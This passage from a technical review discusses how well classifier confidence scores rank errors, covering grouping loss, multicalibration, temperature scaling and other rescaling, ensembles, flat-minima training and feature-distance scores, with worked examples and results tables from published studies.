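This is the same formula rearranged. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) uses this link to propose the economists' index as a measure of how well a calibrated predictor discriminates. In work on medical risk, *Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models* (2023) finds that in perfectly calibrated models, AUROC increases linearly with the standard deviation of the predicted risks for some simple distributions. This follows from the formula because, when a distribution widens but keeps its shape and mean, the average gap grows in proportion to the standard deviation.

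This holds only for calibrated scores. In the medical simulation, the shifted scores have a tenth of the original spread but the same AUROC. Wüthrich proves that η(x) ranks best among calibrated scores, and the formula gives another reason why. Each value of any other calibrated score is the average of η(x) over the inputs that receive that value, and averaging narrows the spread.

### Grouping loss

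Suppose a classifier gives every prediction a score of 0.9, but half of its predictions are certain to be right and the other half have a 0.8 chance of being right. The score is calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. Scoring the first half 1.0 and the second half 0.8 would also be calibrated, and would raise the AUROC to 0.78, the highest any score could achieve here.

The harm done by giving one score to predictions with different chances of being right is called grouping loss. Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, credits the term to Meelis Kull and Peter Flach and notes that Murphy and Winkler had observed the underlying problem in 1977. The exact definition uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct prediction counts as 1 and an error as 0. Let C be the accuracy among all predictions with the same score as a given prediction.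 The Brier score then splits into three parts:

Brier score = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − η)²] + E[η(1 − η)]

The first part is the calibration loss, the second is the grouping loss, and the third is the uncertainty that remains even when η is known. In the example, the calibration loss is 0, the grouping loss is 0.1² = 0.01, and the remaining uncertainty is 0.08. An ordinary calibration test measures only the calibration loss.

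Tasche suggests "information gap loss" as another name, because the score lacks some of the information in the input. Estimating η directly from images or other complex inputs usually takes a huge amount of data. Training a classifier first and then estimating its accuracy at each value of a single score is much easier. Tasche shows that this two-step method can lose accuracy, as measured by the Brier score, unless the score ranks inputs in the same order as their true probabilities.

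The size of the grouping loss does not determine how much it lowers AUROC. Suppose that half of the predictions score 0.9 and half score 0.3, and that within each half, the true chance of being correct is 0.1 above the score for half of the predictions and 0.1 below it for the rest. The grouping loss is again 0.01, but a finer score would raise AUROC only from 0.81 to 0.86. The gain is small because the large difference between 0.9 and 0.3 already provides most of the useful information, whereas in the earlier example all of it was hidden within a single score.

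*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines ranking error as the accuracy lost, at a given coverage, by accepting the predictions with the highest scores instead of those with the highest η. With a constant score of 0.9, a system that accepts half of the predictions at random is right on 90% of them. Accepting the certain half would make it right on all of them, so the ranking error is 10 percentage points. At 90% coverage, even ranking by η gives an accuracy of only about 91.1%, so the ranking error is 1.1 points. A ranking that put every error last would reach 100% at that coverage, but most of the 10-point gap between it and the constant score is due to uncertainty that no score can remove.

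### Estimating grouping loss in trained networks

Grouping loss is hard to measure because η is unknown and most test inputs have only one label. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) introduces a way to estimate a lower bound on it. The paper first proves by construction that a classifier can be calibrated and always predict the more likely class, yet give almost no input its true probability. It also collects passages from textbooks and papers that confuse calibrated scores with true probabilities.

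Their method has four steps:

1. They sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and split each bin into two samples.
2. Using the first sample, they train a decision tree to divide the bin into regions where the network is right more or less often. The tree works on the features from the network's penultimate layer.
3. They compute the accuracy in each region on the second sample, so that the tree cannot profit from patterns that were only chance.
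4. They measure how far the regions' accuracies vary around the accuracy of the whole bin, and subtract two corrections.

If a bin has an accuracy of 0.7 and divides into two equal-sized regions with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, the estimated grouping loss for that bin is 0.01 before the corrections. The true grouping loss may be larger, because the chance of a correct prediction can also vary within a region.

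One correction accounts for chance differences in accuracy between small regions. In a region of 30 predictions that each have a 0.9 chance of being right, the measured accuracy has a variance of 0.003, which would look like grouping loss without the correction. The other correction accounts for the slightly different scores within a bin, since predictions may differ in accuracy for that reason alone.

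Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the method to 27 networks trained on ImageNet, with the MCP as the score. They used ordinary ImageNet photographs, photographs with simulated snow and other corruptions, and ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys, tattoos, origami and other renditions of ImageNet classes. They also tested BART, a language model from 2019. The task was to predict whether a question belonged to a given topic, and BART had been fine-tuned on five of the ten topics. Its score was the probability it assigned to the stated topic being right.

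| Network | Test data | Accuracy (%) | Calibration loss | Lower bound on grouping loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Large | Ordinary ImageNet | 84.1 | 0.015 | 0.002 |
| ConvNeXt Large | Photographs with snow | 43.8 | 0.002 | 0.030 |
| ConvNeXt Large | ImageNet-R | 34.8 | 0.029 | 0.055 |
| ViT-L/16 | Ordinary ImageNet | 79.7 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| ViT-L/16 | Photographs with snow | 40.9 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
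| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-R | 27.4 | 0.096 | 0.044 |
| BART | Topics used in fine-tuning | 88.2 | 0.026 | 0.000 |
| BART | New topics | 71.1 | 0.091 | 0.015 |

ConvNeXt Large is nearly calibrated on snowy photographs, but its accuracy varies widely among predictions with similar scores. Its calibration loss is only 0.002, while its grouping loss, which measures this variation, is at least fifteen times as large. On ImageNet-R, a grouping loss of 0.055 means that a region's accuracy typically differs by about 0.23 from that of all predictions with similar scores. Recalibration removed almost all of the calibration loss on ImageNet-R but hardly changed the grouping loss.

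A likely reason is that, at the same level of confidence, the networks were right more often than average on sketches and less often on tattoos and embroidery. Mixing many kinds of corruption produced a lower estimate than snow alone. Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest that different corruptions may push a region's accuracy in opposite directions and partly cancel out.

On ordinary ImageNet photographs and on BART's familiar topics, they found little or no grouping loss. This is limited evidence of a good ranking, because the estimate is a lower bound that misses any differences the decision tree cannot find. Cattelan and Silva's results suggest that it does miss some. On the same kind of photographs, their normalised logits nearly halved the NAURC of ConvNeXt-Base, a smaller version of ConvNeXt Large. A gain this large would be surprising if predictions with the same MCP all had nearly the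 same chance of being right.

### Multicalibration and predicting the classifier's loss

A natural response to grouping loss is to require calibration within groups of inputs as well as overall. A score that meets this requirement for a chosen collection of groups is called multicalibrated. If the groups were types of rendition, predictions at 0.9 would have to be right 90% of the time on sketches and also on tattoos. This requirement is stronger than ordinary calibration, which can hide large differences between inputs with the same score, but weaker than knowing η for every input, which is generally impossible.

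Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, connect multicalibration with a practical test: whether a second model can predict the first one's loss better than the first model itself does. Their theory covers outcomes with two values, so it applies to a confidence score if the outcome is whether a prediction is right. They define the multicalibration error as the largest value of

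|E[(Y − S) c(x)]|

where Y is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an error, and c(x) is a weight between −1 and 1. The largest value is taken over an allowed collection of weights. If the weights can depend only on the score, the definition reduces to ordinary calibration. If they can also depend on the input, it tests whether the score is systematically too high or too low for some kinds of input. In the example where every prediction scores 0.9, a weight of 1 on the certain half and −1 on the weaker half gives an error of 0.1.

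A confidence score s also implies an estimate of its own expected squared loss, which is s(1 − s) if the score is right. At 0.9 this estimate is 0.09, but in the example the real expected losses are 0.01 for the certain half and 0.17 for the weaker half. A second model that could tell the two halves apart would therefore predict the loss better than the score does.

Gollakota and colleagues prove that such an improvement is possible only if the score is miscalibrated on some recognisable set of inputs. If a second model reduces the mean squared error of the loss estimate by α, comparing the two estimates reveals a multicalibration error of at least α/2. Conversely, given a multicalibration error of size β in the matching form, one can build a loss predictor that improves on the score's own estimate by at least β². For scores above 1/2, the score tends to be too high where the second model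 predicts a higher loss than the score implies, and too low where it predicts a lower loss.

The match is imperfect because a predictor of squared loss cannot reveal miscalibration at a score of 1/2, where the loss is 1/4 whether the prediction is right or wrong. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several loss functions with different blind spots.

If the second model receives only the score, it can improve on the score's own estimate only when the score is not calibrated in the ordinary sense. To detect grouping loss, it needs the input, the classifier's internal features or some outside information. ConfidNet uses internal features and in effect estimates the classifier's loss, so similar reasoning applies to it, although its target and the number of classes differ from those in the theorem. Its small gains over the MCP could mean that the networks' scores had few systematic faults,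 or that ConfidNet failed to find them.

Gollakota and colleagues tested the connection on bank customers' records, using classifiers that predicted which customers would default on credit or respond to a marketing campaign. They trained six kinds of classifier and measured calibration in 13 groups for one dataset and 15 for the other, based on features such as occupation, education and gender. They then trained four kinds of loss predictor, which took both the records and the classifier's probability as input. The worse a classifier's calibration was in its worst group, the more a loss predictor improved on the classifier's own estimate of its loss. Logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks were already well calibrated, and loss predictors barely improved on their estimates, even within individual groups. These experiments support the theory, but the models and data were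 much simpler than those in the image studies.

Even a multicalibrated score can have a low AUROC. Model A's constant score is multicalibrated if each of its predictions has a 95% chance of being right. In that case, only new information could improve the ranking. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an X-ray classifier trained elsewhere. The hospital may have patients' histories and doctors' observations that the developers lacked, and these could show which of the classifier's equally confident predictions are more likely to be wrong.

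## What temperature scaling and other rescaling do to the ranking

Engineers usually calibrate a trained classifier by rescaling its outputs to fit a set of labelled examples. Some methods compute the new score from the MCP alone. Others change the logits before the softmax, so the new score can also depend on the probabilities of the other classes. This second group can change the ranking in more ways.

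### Converting the score alone

If a calibration method replaces each score s with g(s), where g is strictly increasing, every pair of predictions keeps its order and equal scores stay equal. AUROC, the risk-coverage curve and AURC therefore stay the same. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the score, is such a method as long as the fitted curve rises, so it can greatly reduce ECE without changing the ranking.

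Applying a function to the MCP can improve the ranking only if accuracy falls somewhere as the MCP rises. This happens among EfficientNet-V2-XL's most confident predictions, but a strictly increasing function would leave their order unchanged.

Histogram binning sorts the labelled examples into bins by MCP and gives every prediction in a bin the bin's accuracy as its new score, so predictions in the same bin tie. These ties lower AUROC only slightly if the scores are calibrated and spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. With n equal bins, AUROC's excess over 0.5 is then multiplied by 1 − 1/n², so five bins lower AUROC from 0.722 to 0.713.

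Binning can harm the ranking much more when the network is accurate, because most of its scores are close to 1. Suppose half of the predictions have a calibrated score of 0.99 and the other half 0.91. A single bin from 0.9 to 1 gives them all a score of 0.95. ECE is zero before and after binning, but AUROC falls from 0.71 to 0.50, and the error rate at half coverage rises from 1% to 5%.

Bins with few predictions cause a different problem, because their measured accuracies are unreliable. In the six-prediction example from the first section, with five bins of equal width, the correct prediction at 0.70 has a bin to itself and gets a new score of 1. The four predictions above it share a bin and get 0.75, so they now rank below it.

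Isotonic regression prevents such reversals. It fits the non-decreasing function that comes closest to the outcomes, and this function is flat wherever accuracy fails to rise with the score. In the same example it gives these values:

| Original MCP | Outcome | Isotonic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | correct | 1 |
| 0.95 | correct | 1 |
| 0.93 | an error | 2/3 |
| 0.90 | correct | 2/3 |
| 0.70 | correct | 2/3 |
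| 0.60 | an error | 0 |

AUROC rises from 6/8 to 7/8 because the error at 0.93 now ties with two correct predictions that it used to outscore. Isotonic regression cannot lower AUROC on the data used to fit it, because it merges scores only where their order was no better than chance, and a tie counts the same as chance ordering.

That guarantee does not hold on new data. Isotonic regression assigns a score of exactly 1 to every prediction whose MCP is above that of the most confident error in the fitting data. A new error in that range ties with all the correct predictions there, so a user who wants to act on only the most confident few cannot choose among them. The simplest remedy is to report the isotonic score as the probability and rank by the original MCP.

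### Dividing the logits by a temperature

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for calibration in 2017, divides a network's logits by one positive number T before the softmax. Every MCP falls if T is above 1 and rises if T is below 1. The order of the classes within each input stays the same, so the predictions and the accuracy don't change. The order of the predictions by confidence can change, although Corbière and colleagues concluded that it stays the same.

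With two classes that conclusion is right. For any number of classes, the MCP at temperature T is

MCP = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ/T))

where dⱼ is the largest logit minus the logit of class j, and the sum runs over the other K − 1 classes. With two classes the sum has a single term, so every temperature ranks the predictions by the gap between the two logits. The only exception is that a T above 1 can separate predictions that rounding had tied at 1.

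With three classes, the order can change. Suppose input A has logits of 3, 2 and −10, and input B has logits of 3, 1 and 1.

| Temperature | MCP of A | MCP of B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.965 | B |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.787 | B |
| 2 | 0.622 | 0.576 | A |
| 5 | 0.528 | 0.427 | A |

A has one competing class close behind the top class, and B has two that are further behind. At T = 1, A's competing class adds 0.37 to the sum in the formula and B's two add 0.14 each, so B has the smaller sum and the higher MCP. At T = 2, A's adds 0.61 and B's add 0.37 each, so A has the smaller sum and the higher MCP. The order changes at a temperature of about 1.44.

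At low temperatures, the ranking depends on the gap D between the two largest logits. The sum is at least exp(−D/T), the runner-up's own term, and at most K − 1 times that. Taking logarithms gives

D − T log(K − 1) ≤ −T log(Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ/T)) ≤ D

The middle quantity ranks inputs exactly as the MCP does. As T approaches zero, both bounds approach the gap D, so the MCP ranks inputs by D. B's gap is 2 and A's is 1, so B ranks first.

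At high temperatures, exp(−dⱼ/T) is close to 1 − dⱼ/T, and the gaps dⱼ add up to K times the difference between the largest logit and the mean logit μ. The MCP is then approximately

1/K + (largest logit − μ) / (KT)

As the temperature rises, the ranking therefore approaches the ranking by the largest logit minus the mean logit. This difference is 4.67 for A and 1.33 for B, so A ranks first. A's third logit of −10 hardly affects its MCP at T = 1, but it accounts for most of A's lead at high temperatures.

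A high temperature thus gives weight to classes to which the network assigns almost no probability. With 1,000 classes, these can dominate the mean logit. Cattelan and Silva found that the logits of most of the networks they could improve already average about zero, so the largest logit minus the mean is nearly the largest logit itself. The largest logit ranked EfficientNet-V2-XL's errors much worse than the MCP did, so a very high temperature would probably also rank them much worse.

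### Conflicting results on trained networks

Galil and colleagues applied temperature scaling to their 523 ImageNet classifiers, fitting T on 5,000 labelled images and testing on the other 45,000. AUROC and selective prediction improved in most cases, and they describe the gains as consistent and large. The weakest families of networks closed most of the gap to the mid-ranked ones, but the best vision transformers stayed among the top performers.

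Zhu and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When they fitted T on a held-out tenth of the training images, the ranking got worse. When they fitted T on the test images, which is impossible in practice but gives the method its best chance, the improvement was negligible. A poor choice of fitting data therefore cannot be the main reason temperature scaling failed to improve the ranking much.

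The fitted temperatures may explain the disagreement. Galil and colleagues report that networks whose AUROC improved tended to have a fitted T below 1, while AUROC tended to fall for those with a T above 1. A T below 1 corrects underconfidence and reduces the influence of unlikely classes on the ranking, while a T above 1 corrects overconfidence and increases that influence.

Zhu and colleagues do not state their fitted temperatures in the text or tables, so the explanation remains an inference. Their ordinary networks had ECEs of 2.7% to 4.1% on CIFAR-10 and 7.2% to 15.7% on CIFAR-100, but ECE does not show whether confidence was too high or too low. A better clue is that mixup and label smoothing lowered the ResNet110's average confidence in its correct predictions on CIFAR-10, and its ECE improved. One would expect this if the network had been overconfident, and an overconfident network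 normally needs a T above 1.

The number of classes may also matter. By the inequality above, the quantity that ranks the inputs differs from the top-two gap by at most T log(K − 1). At T = 1, this bound is 2.2 for CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 4.6 for CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 6.9 for ImageNet (1,000 classes). It therefore limits how much a change of temperature can reorder predictions more tightly on the CIFAR datasets than on ImageNet, even for networks with the same fitted T.

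### Fitting the temperature for likelihood or for ranking

Both groups used temperature scaling as a calibration method, which normally means choosing the T that gives the correct labels the highest likelihood. The logarithm of the likelihood is easy to differentiate with respect to 1/T. At the best temperature,

average of z_true = average of Σₖ pₖzₖ

where z_true is the logit of the correct class and pₖ is the probability of class k at that temperature. If the left side is larger at T = 1, the network has given its correct classes higher logits than its own probabilities imply, and the fitted T is below 1. If it is smaller, the fitted T is above 1. The condition balances two averages over the whole dataset and does not compare errors with correct predictions, so there is no reason for the resulting T to give the best ranking.

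Temperature scaling also doesn't guarantee the best ECE. Galil and colleagues found that it made ECE worse for some networks, which they attribute to fitting T for likelihood instead of ECE. A fitted T below 1 predicted an improvement in AUROC but not in ECE.

Cattelan and Silva fitted T once to maximize likelihood and once to minimize AURC, which separates the effect of temperature scaling from the effect of the fitting objective. For the AURC fit, they tried every temperature from 0.01 to 3 in steps of 0.01, and the best value was generally below 1. The table gives the NAURC (lower is better) for seven ImageNet classifiers. The last column scores predictions by the gap between the two largest logits. Ranking by maximum class probability approaches this ranking as T goes to 0.

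| Classifier | T = 1 | T fitted for likelihood | T fitted for ranking | Top-two gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-V2-XL | 0.440 | 0.351 | 0.196 | 0.194 |
| MnasNet 1.3 | 0.327 | 0.210 | 0.199 | 0.205 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 0.301 | 0.232 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.298 | 0.215 | 0.175 | 0.176 |
| AlexNet | 0.223 | 0.225 | 0.223 | 0.259 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.191 | 0.194 | 0.191 | 0.204 |
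| VGG16 | 0.184 | 0.185 | 0.184 | 0.205 |

For EfficientNet-V2-XL, the likelihood fit achieved little more than a third of the improvement possible with a single temperature. AUROC shows the same pattern, rising from 77.3% to 81.1% with the likelihood fit and to 86.1% with the ranking fit. For MnasNet 1.3, the likelihood fit was nearly as good as the ranking fit, so how much the two objectives conflict depends on the network.

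The last three networks behave much like those of Zhu and colleagues. Fitting T for likelihood made their ranking slightly worse, and fitting it for ranking did not visibly improve it. These networks classify the same 1,000 kinds of object as the other four, so the number of classes cannot fully explain the conflicting results. Their losses are tiny compared with the gains in the upper rows, which helps explain why Galil and colleagues saw a clear benefit overall.

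Cattelan and Silva also averaged the reduction in NAURC over all 84 classifiers, counting any change of less than 0.01 as zero. The average was 0.037 for the likelihood fit, 0.058 for the ranking fit and 0.055 for the top-two gap. When they cut the number of labelled images from 5,000 to 500, the ranking fit's average fell to 0.052, while the other two hardly changed. With so few labels, the gap is the better choice on average, although the MCP is still better for networks like VGG16. Computing the gap directly is also safer than using a very low temperature, because at T = 0.1, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the MCP to 1 whenever the gap exceeds about 1.7.

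A temperature that improves the ranking can leave the probabilities badly calibrated. In Cattelan and Silva's ImageNet results, fitting T for likelihood reduced ECE from 13.1% to 3.0%, but fitting it for ranking reduced ECE only to 10.4%. A user who needs both good ranking and good calibration can fit T for ranking first and then apply a strictly increasing conversion, such as Platt scaling, to the resulting MCP. The conversion can improve calibration without changing the ranking.

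### Rescaling with more parameters

Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, so the logit zₖ becomes wₖzₖ + bₖ. Dirichlet scaling computes each new logit as a weighted sum of the log probabilities of all the classes plus an offset, with separate weights and a separate offset for each new logit. Both methods can change the ranking, even with two classes, and can also change the predicted classes.

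Suppose a cat-versus-dog classifier gives one image 0.80 for "cat" and another 0.75 for "dog". Vector scaling that only adds 1 to the "dog" logit changes these scores to 0.60 and 0.89, which reverses their order. It also changes the prediction for a third image from "cat" with a score of 0.70 to "dog" with a score of 0.54.

Such changes help if the classifier's "dog" predictions are right more often than its "cat" predictions at the same MCP. That difference is a form of grouping loss, which no conversion of the MCP alone can remove. But such changes may also alter the predictions, so the AUROCs before and after can be computed on different sets of errors.

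Fitting the extra parameters also takes more labelled data. With 1,000 classes, temperature scaling fits one parameter, vector scaling 2,000 and Dirichlet scaling 1,001,000. Five thousand labelled images provide only five per class on average, so Dirichlet scaling needs strong constraints to avoid overfitting.

Partly for this reason, Cattelan and Silva left out methods with many parameters. They did test two small extensions of temperature scaling, both fitted for ranking. Ensemble temperature scaling takes a weighted sum of the original MCP and the MCP at another temperature. Its average NAURC reduction was 0.058, the same as for temperature scaling alone. Entropy-based temperature scaling has two parameters and gives each image its own temperature, depending on how spread out its probabilities are. This raised the average reduction to 0.063 with 5,000 labelled images. With 1,000 images,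 the reduction was 0.059, compared with 0.056 for a single temperature.

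## How much of the overlap other signals can remove

Rescaling can only use information in the logits. A score can also draw on other signals, such as the outputs of several networks or the distance between an input and the training examples. How much these signals can help depends on why the MCP does not rank perfectly. Part of the shortfall is ranking error, the accuracy lost because the score does not order inputs by their correctness probability η(x). The rest would remain even if the score were η(x) itself.

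### Two parts of the shortfall

At coverage c, a perfect ranking of a classifier with accuracy a accepts only correct predictions as long as c is at most a. Above that it has to accept errors too, and its accuracy on accepted predictions is a/c. The shortfall of any score at that coverage splits exactly into two parts:

remaining uncertainty = accuracy with a perfect ranking − accuracy when ranking by η

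ranking error = accuracy when ranking by η − accuracy when ranking by the score

Neither part can be negative. The network in the earlier example gives blurred images an MCP of 0.95 but is right on 60% of them, and gives sharp images an MCP of 0.90 but is right on 98%. If half of the images are blurred, its accuracy is 79%. The table shows the accuracy on accepted predictions and the two parts of the shortfall, in percentage points.

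| Coverage | Perfect ranking | Ranking by η | Ranking by MCP | Remaining uncertainty | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 98 | 60 | 2 | 38 |
| 80% | 98.8 | 83.8 | 74.3 | 15 | 9.5 |
| 100% | 79 | 79 | 79 | 0 | 0 |

A score that detected blur would remove nearly the whole shortfall at 50% coverage. It would remove less than half at 80% coverage, because the system has to accept many blurred images and nothing in the input shows which of them the network misclassifies.

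E-AURC is the shortfall averaged over all coverages, so it includes both parts. A two-class model with exactly correct probabilities and MCPs spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 has no ranking error but still has an E-AURC of 0.091, so a high E-AURC does not prove that the score is poor.

We cannot compute the split directly because we don't know η for a trained network. But no score can rank predictions better than η, so if another score ranks the same predictions better than the MCP, the improvement is a lower bound on the MCP's ranking error. Cattelan and Silva's normalised logits cut the NAURC of EfficientNet-V2-XL by 62%, so at least 62% of that network's E-AURC was ranking error.

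A better classifier can still reduce the remaining uncertainty, since η is the chance that this particular classifier is right. Better inputs, such as a second photograph of the same object, can also reduce it.

### An error in the published bound

Rabanser and Papernot try to divide the shortfall more finely. For two classes, they state that it is at most the sum of three terms. One is the ranking error. The other two are averages over the accepted inputs, where P₁(x) is the true probability of class 1:

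- Bayes noise, the chance that even the best possible classifier is wrong, which is 1 − max(P₁, 1 − P₁);
- approximation error, which they write as |η − P₁|.

A finite test set adds a sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of examples.

The bound as printed fails when P₁ is 0.2 for every input and the classifier always predicts class 1. The classifier is right 20% of the time, so η is also 0.2 and the approximation error is 0. The ranking error is 0 because all inputs have the same η, and the Bayes noise is 0.2, so the three terms add up to 0.2. But the shortfall is 0.8 at any coverage up to 20%, because a perfect ranking would accept only correct predictions. The formula also gives an approximation error of 0.6 to a classifier that always predicts the other class, even though that is the best possible classifier here.

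The appendix repeats the formula. Its proof also assumes that a classifier with accuracy a has η = 1 on at least a fraction a of the inputs, but in this example η is never 1. Rabanser and Papernot describe the term in words as how much worse the classifier is than the best possible one. That difference would be max(P₁, 1 − P₁) − η, which is 0.6 in the example and brings the sum to the correct value, 0.8.

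However, the corrected term and the Bayes noise add up to the average of 1 − η over the accepted inputs, which is the selective risk. The selective risk already includes any harm from poor ranking, so adding the ranking error counts that harm twice. The two-part split avoids both this problem and the earlier one. The mistake does not affect the experiments, which measure E-AURC directly.

### Noise and model capacity

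Rabanser and Papernot started with "two moons", an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. They added random noise at four strengths, with stronger noise making the crescents overlap more. They then fitted models ranging from logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, to a small neural network. More noise lowered accuracy at a given coverage, and simpler models fell further short of a perfect ranking.

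A better score could reduce only one of these two effects. Where noise mixes the crescents, the errors are unpredictable, so the shortfall is remaining uncertainty. With little noise, a straight boundary misclassifies almost every point in whole stretches of a crescent, so η is close to 0 there and close to 1 elsewhere, and nearly all of the shortfall is ranking error. A more flexible model could find these errors, but then it would make more sense to use that model as the classifier.

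Larger networks also came closer to a perfect ranking on CIFAR-100 and on Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 kinds of car. To study label noise in real images, Rabanser and Papernot used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that people had relabelled, and selected the 10%, 25% and 50% of images with the noisiest labels. Accuracy at each coverage fell as the subset became noisier.

This result is weaker evidence than the artificial one. Images that people disagree about may be hard for the network to learn, so the extra errors may not all come from ambiguous labels. Lower accuracy also tends to raise E-AURC by itself.

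### Ensembles and self-adaptive training

Rabanser and Papernot compared the ordinary MCP with temperature scaling, self-adaptive training and an ensemble on CIFAR-100. Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), contains the same comparison. Results are averages over five runs, and lower is better for both measures.

| Network | Measure | MCP | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble of five |
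|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | E-AURC | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| Small convolutional | ECE | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.116 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | E-AURC | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| ResNet-18 | ECE | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | E-AURC | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | ECE | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.030 |

Temperature scaling almost eliminated the small network's calibration error and left its E-AURC nearly unchanged, which agrees with the earlier CIFAR results. On some ImageNet networks, however, changing the temperature reverses the order of enough inputs to improve the ranking greatly. Rabanser and Papernot argue that temperature can hardly ever change the order of two inputs, because their MCPs are equal only at isolated temperatures. This doesn't follow, because the order can reverse at one of those temperatures and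 stay reversed at every temperature beyond it.

Changing the ranking of predictions also does not necessarily improve it. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* recommends binning, vector scaling and Dirichlet scaling for reordering predictions. A few months later, Rabanser and Papernot advised against all three, citing tests in which these methods consistently lowered AUROC.

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks that start from different random weights, and uses the largest average as its score. Suppose one of five networks gives two images an MCP of 0.90 each. The other four also give the predicted class 0.90 on the first image, but give it 0.85, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 on the second. The averages are 0.90 and 0.65, so the ensemble separates two images that the single network scored equally. If all five networks had exactly correct probabilities, they would agree on every image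 and averaging would change nothing, so when they disagree, at least some of the probabilities are wrong.

Self-adaptive training starts with ordinary labels, then replaces each one with a running average of its old value and the network's prediction. If the old value has a weight of 0.9 and the network gives the labelled class a probability of 0.3, the label for that class drops from 1 to 0.93 after one update. It keeps falling if the probability stays low. Unlike in label smoothing, the labels soften most on images where the network gives the labelled class a low probability. In this version, the network also has an extra output for abstaining.

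The ensemble cut E-AURC by 24% for the small network, 21% for the ResNet-18 and 16% for the WideResNet-50. Self-adaptive training cut it by 6%, 15% and 10%. Some of these reductions may come from higher accuracy rather than better ranking, because both methods change the predictions. The medical-image study in an earlier section found that ensembles improved accuracy without consistently improving the ranking. If accuracy rose from 75% to 80% with no change in NAURC, E-AURC would fall by 17%. A cleaner test of the ensemble would keep one network's predictions and use the other four only to score them.

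Rabanser and Papernot also tested whether a small second network could predict a ResNet-18's mistakes from its penultimate-layer features better than the MCP does, the test that Gollakota and colleagues' theory suggests. On CIFAR-100, the second network's advantage grew during training for an ordinary classifier, with or without temperature scaling, but hardly grew for self-adaptive training or an ensemble. On Stanford Cars, the advantage stayed flat only for the ensemble, and on CIFAR-10 it stayed flat for every method.

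They conclude that a classifier is close to the best possible ranking when the second network cannot improve on it, but the evidence for this is not conclusive. They measured how much the advantage had changed since the first pass through the training data, so the curve could be flat even if the second network had an advantage from the start. A small network may also miss a signal that a larger one would use.

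### Flat minima

Training can also directly target a better ranking. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the earlier finding that calibration methods often harm the ranking of errors. Methods designed to detect unfamiliar classes often harm it too, because they lower the confidence of correct predictions on familiar classes.

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to train for flat minima, where the loss stays low when the network's weights change slightly. If the correct class's logit is only 0.1 above the next highest, a small change in the weights can turn the prediction into an error, but a lead of 5 is much safer. A network that tolerates such changes should therefore give correct predictions large leads. Zhu and colleagues expect this training to lower confidence on errors but not on correct predictions. They also found that a network's ranking of its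 errors overfits easily during training, and flat minima are a known way to limit overfitting.

In their experiments, the method outperformed earlier ones on ordinary data, on data where some classes have few training examples, and on shifted images. The reasoning explains why correct predictions should be robust, but it is less clear why confidence in errors should fall, since the reasoning also allows errors to have a large lead. The support for flat minima therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

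A more elaborate output layer may add less. Evidential deep learning trains a network to output a Dirichlet distribution, as Tsiligkaridis's networks do, to represent how much evidence supports its probabilities. Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, replaced the training loss with simpler ones that depend only on the average probabilities. An ordinary softmax classifier is a special case of this approach. On recordings of spoken commands, the simpler versions did about as well at selective prediction as the original.

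### Distances to training examples

The features in a network's penultimate layer offer another signal, because an image with a high MCP may still lie far from every training example of the predicted class. Trust Score divides the distance to the nearest training example of any other class by the distance to the nearest one of the predicted class, so a high value means that the image is much closer to the predicted class than to any other. Trust Score did well on Corbière and colleagues' MNIST perceptron, but it ranked errors worse than the MCP on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

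Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested it and many other scores on ImageNet networks under 77 kinds of shift. Of these, 75 are corruptions from ImageNet-C. The other two are ImageNet-R, which contains renditions of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are especially hard for classifiers. The table gives the average E-AURC in thousandths for three of the five main networks. The last row is their own method, CANARY.

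| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 58.2 | 61.4 | 87.5 |
| Trust Score | 69.3 | 62.7 | 89.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 320.1 | 77.6 | 109.7 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours of any class | 270.5 | 247.1 | 193.8 |
| CANARY | 57.8 | 56.9 | 78.0 |

The feature distances alone perform worse than the MCP on all three networks, and some perform much worse. On ViT-B/16, the nearest-neighbour distance has an average AUROC of 49.4%, no better than chance. Researchers designed most of these scores to detect unfamiliar inputs, but an image can look familiar and still lie between two classes.

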